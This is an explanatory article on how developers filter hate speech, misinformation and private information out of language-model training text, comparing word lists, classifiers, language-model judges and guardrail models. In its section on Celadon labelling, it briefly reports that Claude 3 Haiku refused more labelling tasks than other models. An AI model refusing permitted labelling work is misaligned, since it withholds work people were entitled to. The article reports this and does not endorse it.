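# Filtering hate speech, misinformation and personal information out of AI training text, and learning the norms from users

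## How training text is collected and filtered

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It acquires this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a body of text that developers call the training corpus. Most of that text comes from the web, and the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages is free for anyone to download. The web contains insults, false claims and private telephone numbers, and a model can learn from all of them. Developers therefore run the raw pages through a series of filters, here meaning any procedure for deciding which text stays in the corpus.

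There is too much training text for people to read it all. The AI company Reflection started from 245 billion raw web pages when it built its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At that scale, software makes nearly every decision, using the information its designers gave it, such as a list of web addresses, a list of words, thousands of labelled examples or a page of instructions. How well a filter works depends largely on whether that information is enough for the decision and on who supplied it.

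### From web page to training text

A page from a town's discussion forum might show residents arguing about a new hostel for refugees. One resident tells a refugee to go back where she came from. Another writes that the polling station has moved to the primary school, and a third posts the hostel manager's mobile number.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, has to fetch this page first. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt. The Swiss developers of the open model Apertus also apply these requests to earlier crawls, so if an owner opts out this year, they remove the copies of the same address collected in the past (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Some developers discard whole sites at this stage. OpenAI (2025) excludes sites that mainly gather personal data and sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material.

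The saved page is HTML code, full of menus, footers and advertising. An extraction program keeps the main text and discards the rest. It may remove the forum's name or a notice at the foot of the page along with the menus, so later filters can't use them. A language detector then scores the text. For English corpora, this test alone can remove most pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), only 24.3% of a sample of raw Common Crawl pages passed the language test of DCLM-baseline, a public research pipeline.

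The next step is to remove duplicates. Software computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint, and a looser method catches texts that are nearly the same. Exact matching alone cut the CuraWeb corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion (*CuraWeb*, 2026). Removing duplicates saves computation. It also makes a trained model less likely to reproduce passages of its corpus, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in its notice on model training.

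Quality filters remove text that would teach a model little, such as keyword spam or pages of repeated lines. Developers usually apply fixed rules first and then a trained model. The company Reflection had 100.8 trillion tokens (chunks of text, often a few characters long) of English web text before it removed near-duplicates and 47.0 trillion afterwards. Fixed rules cut this to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion.

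If earlier steps haven't removed the forum page, a filter for harmful content checks it next and may drop the whole page. A redaction tool may replace the telephone number with a placeholder and leave the rest. Whatever remains goes into training.

The order of these steps varies between pipelines. FineWeb, a public corpus, starts by filtering out a list of unwanted sites and ends by removing near-duplicates, while the Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) masks personal information before it runs its learned quality filter. *FLUX* (2026) nonetheless describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. Similar designs can still keep quite different shares of the same pages. Of the raw pages that passed language identification in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the FineWeb pipeline kept 33.2%, and the pipeline for C4, an older corpus from Google, kept 46.8%.

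Most discarded text is removed for reasons unrelated to harm. In CuraWeb, exact deduplication removed about 143 billion documents, while a blocklist of spam and adult sites removed 2.3 billion.

### The main kinds of filter

A site list excludes all text from the web addresses on it, while a word list filters pages by the words they contain. Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* recounts that the makers of C4 dropped any page containing even one of more than 400 listed words. For a German model, *From Data to Device* (2026) uses a less strict version that removes a text only when listed words make up too large a share of it.

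A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score each text for a category such as hate speech. Quality filters, which may be rules or classifiers, score how useful a text is for training, and they can remove or keep harmful text without anyone intending it. A language-model judge is a general language model that assesses each text, usually by following written instructions. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes adapting existing language models to score every document for qualities that include factual accuracy and safety.

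### Hate speech, misinformation and privacy violations

Whether a text does harm depends on more than its words. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, list other factors: the immediate and historical context, where the text comes from, whom it targets and who encounters it. They argue that small differences in these factors can matter a great deal. The forum page contains three harms, and recognising each one requires a different kind of information.

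Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion or gender. "Go back where you came from" is hate speech when a resident says it to a refugee, but not when the refugee recounts the incident or a newspaper reports it. To tell these cases apart, a filter has to identify who is speaking to whom, and why. The surrounding sentences often make this clear, but a short post separated from its thread may contain no clues.

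Misinformation consists of false or misleading factual claims, whether or not the author means to deceive. The sentence "The polling station has moved to the primary school" is polite and well formed, but its truth depends on what the election office decided, and it may be accurate in May and wrong in October. A filter cannot tell whether it is true from the text alone and needs information about the world on the relevant date. Kirk and colleagues use a similar example to show how falsehoods can harm individuals and society at once, because people who go to the wrong place cannot vote and the election suffers.

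A privacy violation occurs when personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person, reaches an audience nobody intended it for. For example, a hostel may list its manager's phone number on its contact page so that people can call, but the same number posted in an angry thread exposes her to harassment. A simple pattern-matching program finds the number equally well in both places. To identify the violation, it would also need to establish whether the number belongs to a private person or a front desk, and where the information was meant to go.

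Different people hold these pieces of knowledge. Members of a community can often tell an attack from a quotation or a joke among friends. Officials, experts and reference works can settle many factual claims, and the manager is the best authority on where she wanted her number to circulate. A filter that has only the text can recover some of what community members know. It can check factual claims only to the extent that its training stored the relevant facts, and it usually lacks information about what the manager wanted.

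### Precision, recall and the threshold

Any filter that looks for a category of text has four possible outcomes.

| | Text belongs to the category | Text does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter flags it** | Harmful text goes (true positive) | Harmless text goes (false positive) |
| **Filter passes it** | Harmful text stays (false negative) | Harmless text stays (true negative) |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, calculated as true positives divided by the total of the top row. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the filter flags, calculated as true positives divided by the total of the left-hand column. A filter that flags every text on the web has perfect recall but very low precision, because most of those texts don't belong to the category.

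Reflection publishes accuracy figures for a filter with a simpler task. Its software for turning scanned documents into text sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself, and the filter looks for the spoiled pages. The filter has a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and it wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that roughly 550 of every 100,000 pages are spoiled, and that the filter catches about 510 of them, misses about 40 and throws out about 60 good pages.

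If spoiled pages were ten times rarer, the same detector would catch about 51 of them and still throw out 60 good ones, so more than half of the pages it threw out would be good. The same arithmetic applies to any harm that makes up a small part of the web, so a low rate of false alarms on ordinary text is weak evidence that a filter is precise.

How high these figures can go depends partly on whether the text contains the information needed for the decision. Language is easy to identify because a sentence is enough to show it, and the detector in *CORTEX* (2026) has a recall of 0.984 for Chinese and 1.000 for English on a standard test. The examples of the refugee, the polling station and the telephone number are harder because they require information that isn't in the text.

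A classifier gives each text a score, and developers have to choose the threshold at which a text is removed. A low threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. Raising it usually improves precision but lowers recall. Developers' choices can differ widely, as they do in language detection, where a high score keeps a text. CuraWeb required a score above 0.5 for English, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set 0.87 for its Portuguese corpus, though with a different detector, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, which can't be settled by measuring the classifier, and people will disagree about it for hate speech or privacy.

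### Corpus filtering, moderation and output blocking

Social platforms and chatbots use many of the same tools for other purposes. Moderators remove posts from a place where people are reading them. The European Commission's *User content moderation* guide, written for the Commission's own websites, lists off-topic comments among the inappropriate content that staff should find and delete as fast as possible. Whether a comment is off-topic depends on the discussion around it, which the moderator can see. A corpus filter works on copies, perhaps years later and with much of the context gone. Deleting a copy leaves the original post online and changes only what a model learns.

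Output blocking happens after training, while people are using the system. OpenAI (2025) reports that it filters sexual material involving children out of its training data and separately runs classifiers on text, images and sound in real time. Developers can also train a language model, called a guardrail model, to check requests and answers against a list of safety categories, and they can adjust it without changing the model it protects. Mistakes in the corpus are much harder to fix. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), poor filtering may come to light only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may mean training the model again from scratch.

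### What developers disclose

Before building its own quality classifier, Reflection tested two widely used public ones on a small set of deliberately difficult documents, including well-written texts on taboo subjects. It measured the probability that a classifier ranks a good document above a bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The public classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. The company also found that a standard set of quality rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in its curated technical web text.

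The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers harmful content in one paragraph. Reflection filtered out "not safe for work" material and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all its pretraining data. The paragraph does not mention hate speech or misinformation, and it gives no method, threshold, quantity or error rate. Two of the signals that Reflection computes for each web page, a count of blocked words and the site's category on a public blocklist, could be used in such a filter, but the paragraph does not mention them. The company promises detection tailored to individual harms in the future. The report gives the precision of Reflection's blank-page detector (98.2%) but no comparable figure for its removal of personal information.

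Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives pretraining filters one sentence, which lists among their aims "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". Elsewhere it says that Google DeepMind removed "certain personal information". The report's list of policies on what the finished model may produce includes hate speech, with the dehumanising of protected groups as its example, but not misinformation.

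OpenAI's description of its filtering has changed little from one model to the next. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it used its moderation tool and safety classifiers to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content. For GPT-5.6, it mentioned only the classifiers and changed "prevent" to "prevent or reduce". OpenAI did not state in either passage how much text the classifiers removed.

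The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission began enforcing this requirement in August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the official template, whose last part covers how the provider removes illegal content. OpenAI writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". This part of the template is narrow, since a great deal of misinformation and some hate speech are legal.

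The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. Its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries that the lab found and 46 models for which it believes one is missing. GPT-6 Astra's summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's has a C and a D+. The summary for the first version of Apertus has an A and an A+, so a fuller account is evidently possible, at least for a developer that publishes its data. The grades contain little information about filtering, because only 17 of the 242 checks in Blankvoort and colleagues' method concern data processing, and those also cover copyright opt-outs.

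Outsiders therefore cannot work out the precision or recall of the harm filters behind these commercial models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026) surveys 55 technical reports and compares filtering strategies experimentally. Most evidence on how often filters err comes from experiments of this kind, which use public corpora and classifiers that researchers can run themselves.

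## Word lists and the errors they make

The simplest filter for harmful text is a list of forbidden words. C4, a corpus Google built in 2019, is the best-documented case. Google published its filtering rules, and other researchers later rebuilt the corpus with and without the word list to examine the pages the list had removed.

### The C4 rule

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google's team filtered the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. They deleted every page that contained any entry on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". Other rules removed less text. When a page contained the word "Javascript", which usually came from a warning about browser settings, they deleted only the line with that word.

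Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 and measured how much the word list had removed. C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, but would have had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens without the list. The list therefore removed less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each and the remaining ones about 430. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule that deletes a page for a single match disproportionately removes long documents, whatever they are about.

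The list affected how Google's T5 model, which was trained on C4, splits words into pieces. Google derived T5's English vocabulary from the cleaned text, where "sex" never appeared, so the model splits that word into "s" and "ex".

### A list made for search suggestions

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company. Its engineers wanted to keep certain words out of the suggestions that appear when a customer types in the search box. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the question they used to choose entries: "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" The engineers add that the answer is subjective and varies with culture, language and place, and that they had to make their best guess.

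That question suits a search box, where a customer who is wrongly denied a suggestion can type the word anyway and loses a second or two. In a corpus filter, the same word-list entry deletes an entire page, and nobody is there to notice the mistake.

Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in 2022 about why the team borrowed the list. None of the team's nine engineers was responsible for the dataset, and they had little time. They were reluctant to decide what counted as good web content, and Google would not have let them release their own exclusion list. Using someone else's list left that decision to its makers, engineers at an image library who had written it for a different purpose. The creator called borrowing the list "the best bad option" and also described the filtering as "bone-headed".

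The list was easy to borrow because it is free, covers 28 languages, and has only 403 entries in English, according to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). By spring 2025, programmers had made 673 public copies of its repository, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Later projects also adopted the rule through C4. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes applying C4's filters to part of the model's web data and removing documents that contained toxic words.

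### The audit of the deleted pages

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 pages that the list had removed from C4. They weighted the words on each page, giving high weights to words that were frequent there but rare elsewhere, and then grouped similar pages into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

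The remaining 69% included some clusters of hate speech, and pages in the other clusters may also have been harmful, because a cluster's topic is only a rough guide to any one page in it. Still, the clusters show that the list removed large amounts of text on subjects that nobody had set out to exclude.

The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, such as "Muslim", "woman" and "gay". For each one, they compared the number of deleted pages containing it with the number expected by chance. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest link with deletion. They read a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were not offensive or sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

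These percentages come from a small number of pages. If each word had its own sample of 50, they represent 11 and 18 pages, and the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the list often removed what C4's makers wanted removed. But if a quarter or a third of the pages a filter deletes on a subject are mistakes, it will remove much of the ordinary writing about that subject.

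The largest differences were between dialects. The list removed 42% of the pages that the researchers' software labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages had the White-aligned label and 0.07% had the African American one.

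### What the dialect labels can show

The labels came from a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race and ethnicity. The model learned which words are typical of tweets from areas where many residents are Black, Hispanic or white. It estimates a probability for each of four varieties of English in a web page. Dodge and colleagues used the most probable variety as the page's label.

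The method cannot identify who wrote a page, and Dodge and colleagues deliberately chose not to try. It may also mislabel a page's dialect, because web pages differ from tweets. To check this, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics to read texts from C4 that the model had labelled as that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

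The 42% figure is therefore a deletion rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, not for Black authors or even for African American English. It may also be partly circular, because if some of the listed swear words were common in the tweets that the model linked to Black neighbourhoods, the same word could cause a page to be both labelled and deleted.

Grammar is a better test of whether the list disproportionately removes African American English, because word lists don't contain grammar. Deas and colleagues searched the labelled texts for 17 constructions found in the dialect, including the dropped verb in "he at home", and all of them became less frequent after the list was applied. So the list probably does remove this dialect disproportionately, but the original percentages make the size of the difference look much more certain than it is.

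### Why harmless pages match

Many words have several senses. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022), a study of automatic captions on children's videos, gives the example of "killer", which is harmless in "killer whale". The filter for the Dutch model in *Fietje* (2024) deleted any document containing "zak", which can be an insult but is also the ordinary word for a bag. The developer deliberately chose wide coverage and planned to refine the list later. A program that searches inside longer words makes more mistakes of this kind, such as finding an obscenity in the name of the English town of Scunthorpe.

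Other pages match because someone is quoting or discussing an offensive word. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects news sentences that contain words from common blocklists. One reports that a man called a woman a "terrorist". Another is about a legal argument over whether gays and lesbians lack political power. A third tells gay people to keep their "disgusting perversion" in the closet. A word list treats all three the same way because it can't distinguish a report of abuse from the abuse itself.

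Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. Members of a group sometimes take a word that outsiders have used against them and use it among themselves with affection or pride. Dodge and colleagues cite research finding that people consider one such anti-Black slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Even a careful human reader may be unable to judge an anonymous post containing the slur, because the judgment depends on who wrote it.

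### Why hateful pages do not match

A word list would miss "Go back where you came from" because it contains no word that anyone would put on the list. Polite hate speech is common, and some people avoid offensive words deliberately. In *Very Fine People*, Hemphill compared about a million posts from a white nationalist forum and from "alt-right" Twitter accounts with half a million ordinary Reddit comments. The white supremacists swore less than the Reddit users. Hemphill argues that avoiding profanity helps them appear respectable and evade simple detection, and she recommends that platforms give profanity less weight. She selected posts by the network they came from, and nobody judged whether each one was hateful, so her results show how people in these networks write but not how much hate speech a word list would miss.

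Some groups also use coded terms, whose hostile meaning is clear mainly to insiders. The words in "Great Replacement" are ordinary, but together they name a conspiracy theory about the decline of white people. Compilers can add the phrase to a list once they have heard of it, but the filter will then also delete newspaper articles that explain the theory, and it will still miss new coded terms.

Altered spelling defeats exact matching. In the texts that passed C4's word-list filter, Deas and colleagues found words disguised with asterisks and spellings such as "fuk". *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, an enlarged successor to Shutterstock's list, adds variants to try to catch disguised words. Its English file has 12,996 entries, more than thirty times as many as the original.

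Coverage of other languages is very uneven. The same successor has 12,639 entries for Polish, many of them grammatical forms of the same words, but only 115 for Zulu, 71 for Amharic and 18 for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Its makers ask native speakers to review the files. A word that is obscene in one language can also be harmless in another. The German word "dick" means "thick", so an English list applied to German text may count a harmless description as an obscenity.

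### How the errors add up

Invented numbers can illustrate how these errors affect a corpus. Suppose 2,000 of 1,000,000 pages are hateful, and a word list flags 60% of them and 5% of the other 998,000. The 5% is not extreme, given that C4's list removed nearly 8% of all pages.

The list flags 1,200 hateful pages and 49,900 others, or 51,100 in total. Its precision is 1,200 divided by 51,100, which is about 2%. It misses 800 hateful pages. The developer could respond by cutting the list down to a few unmistakable slurs or by adding more words, with results like these:

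| | Short list | Original list | Longer list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful pages flagged | 400 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Other pages flagged | 998 | 49,900 | 99,800 |
| Hateful pages missed | 1,600 | 800 | 500 |
| Recall | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The longer list flags another 50,200 pages, of which only 300 are hateful. When one match is enough to flag a page, adding a word never unflags a page, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision falls when the newly flagged pages are less often hateful than those already flagged. This is usually the case, because people tend to list the clearest words first and ambiguous ones later. However, adding a newly coined slur with no other meaning could improve both recall and precision.

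### Softer versions of the rule

Several developers have kept word lists but applied them less strictly. *IT5* (2022) used a hand-picked subset of the list for an Italian corpus and deleted only the sentences containing those words. In *LiLiuM* (2024), eBay's researchers kept pages with fewer than five matches. In *From Data to Device*, German developers filtered documents by the share of listed words and set the limit at 0.5% to avoid losing those with a single isolated swear word.

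Counting matches and measuring their share of the text can lead to opposite decisions. A 100-word post with one slur passes eBay's test but fails the German one, because 1% of its words are on the list. A 5,000-word court judgment that quotes the slur six times fails eBay's test and passes the German one. The German rule seems better suited to hate speech, which is often short, but it cannot distinguish a short insult from a short news item about one.

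*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter that looked for banned words in web addresses instead of page text and removed about 1% of pages. *FLUX* describes a pipeline that dropped the C4 list and deleted unwanted lines instead of whole pages. It kept 16.4% more text than a version with the list and other standard page-level filters. Several other rules also changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping the list.

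### The case for lists

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. In *Negative words can be harmful*, the blogger xuhuizhou wants developers to stop using Shutterstock's list in particular, but concedes that word lists are convenient and easy to apply to trillions of tokens.

The most obvious advantage of word lists is that they take little compute, since looking up words requires no trained model. By comparison, *FLUX* reports that a small neural classifier took 1,290 minutes to score 100 billion tokens for quality. *From Data to Device* applied its rules and lists first for this reason, and together they cut the text from 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion before any learned model processed it.

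People can also inspect a list and correct it. Anyone can read 403 entries and object to one, which is impossible with the millions of numbers inside a classifier. The developers of the RefinedWeb corpus corrected a list of 4.6 million banned web addresses. They tested it on 832 million pages, checked by hand every address that matched more than 4,000 times, and found blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 wrongly listed sites accounted for a significant portion of the data the list removed, so taking them off the list quickly fixed a large error.

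Applying the same list to the same page always gives the same result. Google's lawyers did not let the C4 team release the corpus, Orr reports, but outsiders could reconstruct it from the published code. This works only if everyone uses the same version of the list. The Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list and a rule that removes any page containing a listed word should have left none. Shutterstock invited the public to add words to the list, so "swastika" may have been added after Google made its copy.

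Lists can also find hate speech that quality filters miss. One common quality filter measures how predictable a page is to a model trained on good text such as Wikipedia. *What's in the Box?* (2021) found that this method removed many sexual websites but did not detect much of the hate speech that word counts and other statistical methods had flagged.

These advantages matter most when a list is a first pass and a more accurate filter makes the final decision. In the invented example, the original list would send 51,100 pages, about a twentieth of the corpus, to a second filter, which could keep most of the harmless ones. The second filter could not remove the 800 hateful pages that the list missed, because it would never receive them. A first pass therefore needs high recall, but it can have low precision as long as a match alone does not delete the page.

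In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a word list that prioritised recall. They wanted to know whether training on text about badly behaved AI affects how a language model behaves, so they needed a corpus with almost no discussion of AI, rather than one free of hate speech. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 portrayed AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and the final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text.

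Some terms on the list, such as "Skynet" and "large language models", are enough on their own to flag a page. Others count only in combination, so a page containing "robot" passes unless it also contains a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". Requiring two words gives the filter a little of the context that single words lack.

The list caught all 230 documents, but the researchers designed it to catch them, so its recall on unseen text could be lower. Like other word lists, it also flags irrelevant text. The word "transformer" is enough to flag a document, although it can also mean a piece of electrical equipment, and one flagged document was largely a podcast advertisement for a networking course. Tice and colleagues accepted such losses because they wanted to be confident that they had removed most of the text about AI, and precise filtering was not the aim of their experiment. They consider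 the method probably unsuitable for training commercial models and suggest adding further stages or using a language model as a classifier. The 2026 audit *What Are They Filtering Out?* compares these more elaborate kinds of filter.

### Misinformation and private facts

Word lists work for hate speech to the extent that some words appear mostly in hateful text. False claims have no such vocabulary. "The polling station has moved to the primary school" uses the same words whether it is true or false. Listing "vaccine" or "election fraud" would remove corrections along with falsehoods, and probably a larger share of the corrections, since fact-checkers tend to name the claim they are rejecting.

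A list of websites is more useful than a word list for filtering misinformation, because it draws on what someone already knows about the source. The blocklist of web addresses in *From Data to Device* includes a category for fake news. C4's word list had no information about sources, and the Washington Post found sites in the corpus that it associated with misinformation and the QAnon conspiracy theory.

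Most private facts are just as hard to list. Telephone numbers and email addresses have recognisable formats, so a program can search for the pattern instead of the words. But "the hostel manager is being treated for depression" contains only common words, and the same sentence might come from a novel. Adding people's names to the list wouldn't help much, because many names, such as Rose, Mark and Grace, are also ordinary words, and most pages that name a person reveal nothing private. A complete list would also have to include the name of everyone it was meant to protect.

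## Classifiers and language models as judges of hate speech

Unlike a word list, a classifier uses all the words in a text. In principle, it can learn to distinguish a slur in a court judgment from the same slur in a threat, and to recognize a hostile sentence that contains no slur. Whether it does depends largely on its training examples and the people who label them.

### How a classifier is made

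*Dolma* (2024) describes two small classifiers, one for "hate" and one for obscenity, that the Allen Institute for AI trained to clean its public corpus of three trillion tokens, also called Dolma. The institute started with Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public set of forum comments in which each comment can have any of six tags: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate. For the "hate" classifier, it used every tagged comment as a positive example, except those tagged only "obscene", and untagged comments as negative examples. An insult therefore counts as "hate" even if it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group.

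The institute then trained a fastText model on these examples. FastText turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and calculates a score between 0 and 1. During training, software repeatedly compares the score with the label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The model is very fast, but averaging discards most of the word order.

Finally, the institute scored its web text sentence by sentence and deleted every sentence above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. The institute chose 0.4 because it needed the extra text. The classifier scores each sentence separately, so "Go back where you came from" gets the same score whether a resident says it to a refugee or the refugee recounts it.

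Many studies use Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that the service's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a larger classifier, trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to match Perspective's performance. The paper compares the two classifiers' scores on 50,000 web documents, which can show that they agree but not that either is right. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which researchers will not be able to rerun the original.

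Classifiers can flag far more text than word lists do. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 for toxic language and flagged 0.01% of documents using a word list and 5.75% using a classifier. The word-list figure was bound to be low because Google had already filtered C4 with a word list. The classifier figure may include polite or disguised hate that lists miss, but it may also include many mistakes, because a document counted as toxic if even one sentence was flagged.

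### Conditional-likelihood filtration

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* describes how researchers at the AI company Cohere tried to find hateful text without labelled examples, using what a language model had already learned in pretraining. They wrote "trigger phrases" that stated the views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They added each phrase after the opening of a document and had the model calculate how probable the phrase was there. A racist phrase should be more probable after racist text than after a recipe.

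The model's estimate is p(t | d), the probability of the trigger phrase t given the document d. It comes from the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the document and the tokens before it. Such numbers are tiny, so the researchers used their logarithms, which are negative and lie closer to zero for more probable phrases. A document's score was its highest value for any phrase:

score(d) = max over t of log p(t | d)

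The researchers first applied a word list, then removed documents that scored above −4.0. This second step cut the corpus by 3.7%.

Eleven Cohere employees read a sample of documents to check the ranking. Of those proposed for removal, 9.43% were harmful, a category that included propaganda and misinformation as well as hate speech. Another 5.86% discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83.16% were harmless. Of the documents proposed for keeping, 0.66% were harmful. Harmful text was about fourteen times as common among the documents proposed for removal, but fewer than 10% of those documents were harmful.

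The share of harmful documents that the filter caught depends on how much of the corpus the first group represents. If the group is the 3.7% that the researchers removed, the filter caught about 35% of the harmful documents. If it is the top 10% of scores, which the paper also mentions, the figure is about 61%.

The phrase "Antifa is anti-American" seems to have picked out text on or near American politics, whatever attitude the text expressed, which may explain the low precision. The documents removed with it include a news report about Donald Trump's complaints over German car exports, a comment on flu deaths, and a newspaper's rules for keeping its comment section civil.

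The method's main advantage is that anyone can redirect it by writing a new phrase. The researchers warn that this also makes it easy to abuse, because a government could write phrases to remove its opponents' speech. The method also needs a fairly large model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) worked, while models with 128 million and 355 million did not reliably find the right text. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the model's training data contained more political news.

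### Celadon and historical text

Classifiers trained on recent web comments can fail on older writing. The company Pleias trains models on public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested an existing toxicity classifier on this material. The classifier gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors also made the text harder to classify. A word list would have made mistakes too, since "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers always meant a female dog or another animal.

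The team built its own classifier, Celadon, which scores each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence and abuse. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively gets 0. One that implies a prejudice gets 1, one that states it clearly gets 2, and one that promotes hatred or calls for violence gets 3. This scale may help the classifier learn the difference between expressing a prejudice and reporting it.

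Nearly all of Celadon's labels came from another language model. The researchers labelled only 15 passages themselves and used them to compare three models. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and refused most often. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, came closest to the human scores, so the team had it label two million passages in nine languages and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. Using Llama as the filter would have been much slower. Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons* reports that Llama takes 3.4 hours to label 100,000 passages and Celadon takes five minutes.

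On new passages, Celadon gave the same disability score as Llama 98.5% of the time. A program that always answered 0 would have done about as well, because 97.9% of the training passages had that score. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, Celadon reached 70–75% in the five categories. These figures measure how closely Celadon's scores match Llama's. The evidence that Llama's scores match people's judgments comes from a handful of passages.

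Pleias limits the damage from mistakes by adding warnings to the passages Celadon flags or rewriting them, instead of deleting them. If a passage's five scores add up to 4–6, or if one score is 3 and the rest are 0, Llama writes a content warning for it. If they add up to 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage without the toxic content, or returns it unchanged if it finds none. Pleias rewrote about 1% of its data. It avoided deletion because public-domain text is scarce and deletion tends to remove writing by and about marginalised groups.

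### Guardrail models

A guardrail model takes a text and a list of harm categories, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and names the category. It starts as a general language model, so it has been trained on far more text than a fastText classifier. It may therefore recognise a coded term or historical reference that its safety training didn't cover.

A guardrail model's categories are the ones its developer cares about. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models of about eight billion parameters each. Meta took Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories, which include privacy and intellectual property, from its own usage policy. MD-Judge comes from an academic project with 66 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics and can also answer "controversial" when a verdict depends on context or policy.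 A system's users can write their own policies for such a model, as covered in a later section.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Because there are many kinds of filter, it matters whether they remove the same text. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) first read 55 technical reports on language models in English to see which filters developers use. They found eight approaches, including training only on trusted sources, word lists, classifiers and vague references to a safety policy.

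The survey also found that disclosure had declined. Early reports, such as the one on Google's BERT, hardly discussed harmful text. After criticism of large models in 2021, several developers described their filters in detail and released them. More recent reports tend to offer only a generic sentence or two about filtering, with exceptions such as Dolma. The survey lists ten models whose reports mention no filter for harm. It may be slightly too harsh in including GPT-4, since *Dolma* notes that OpenAI reported using word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies.

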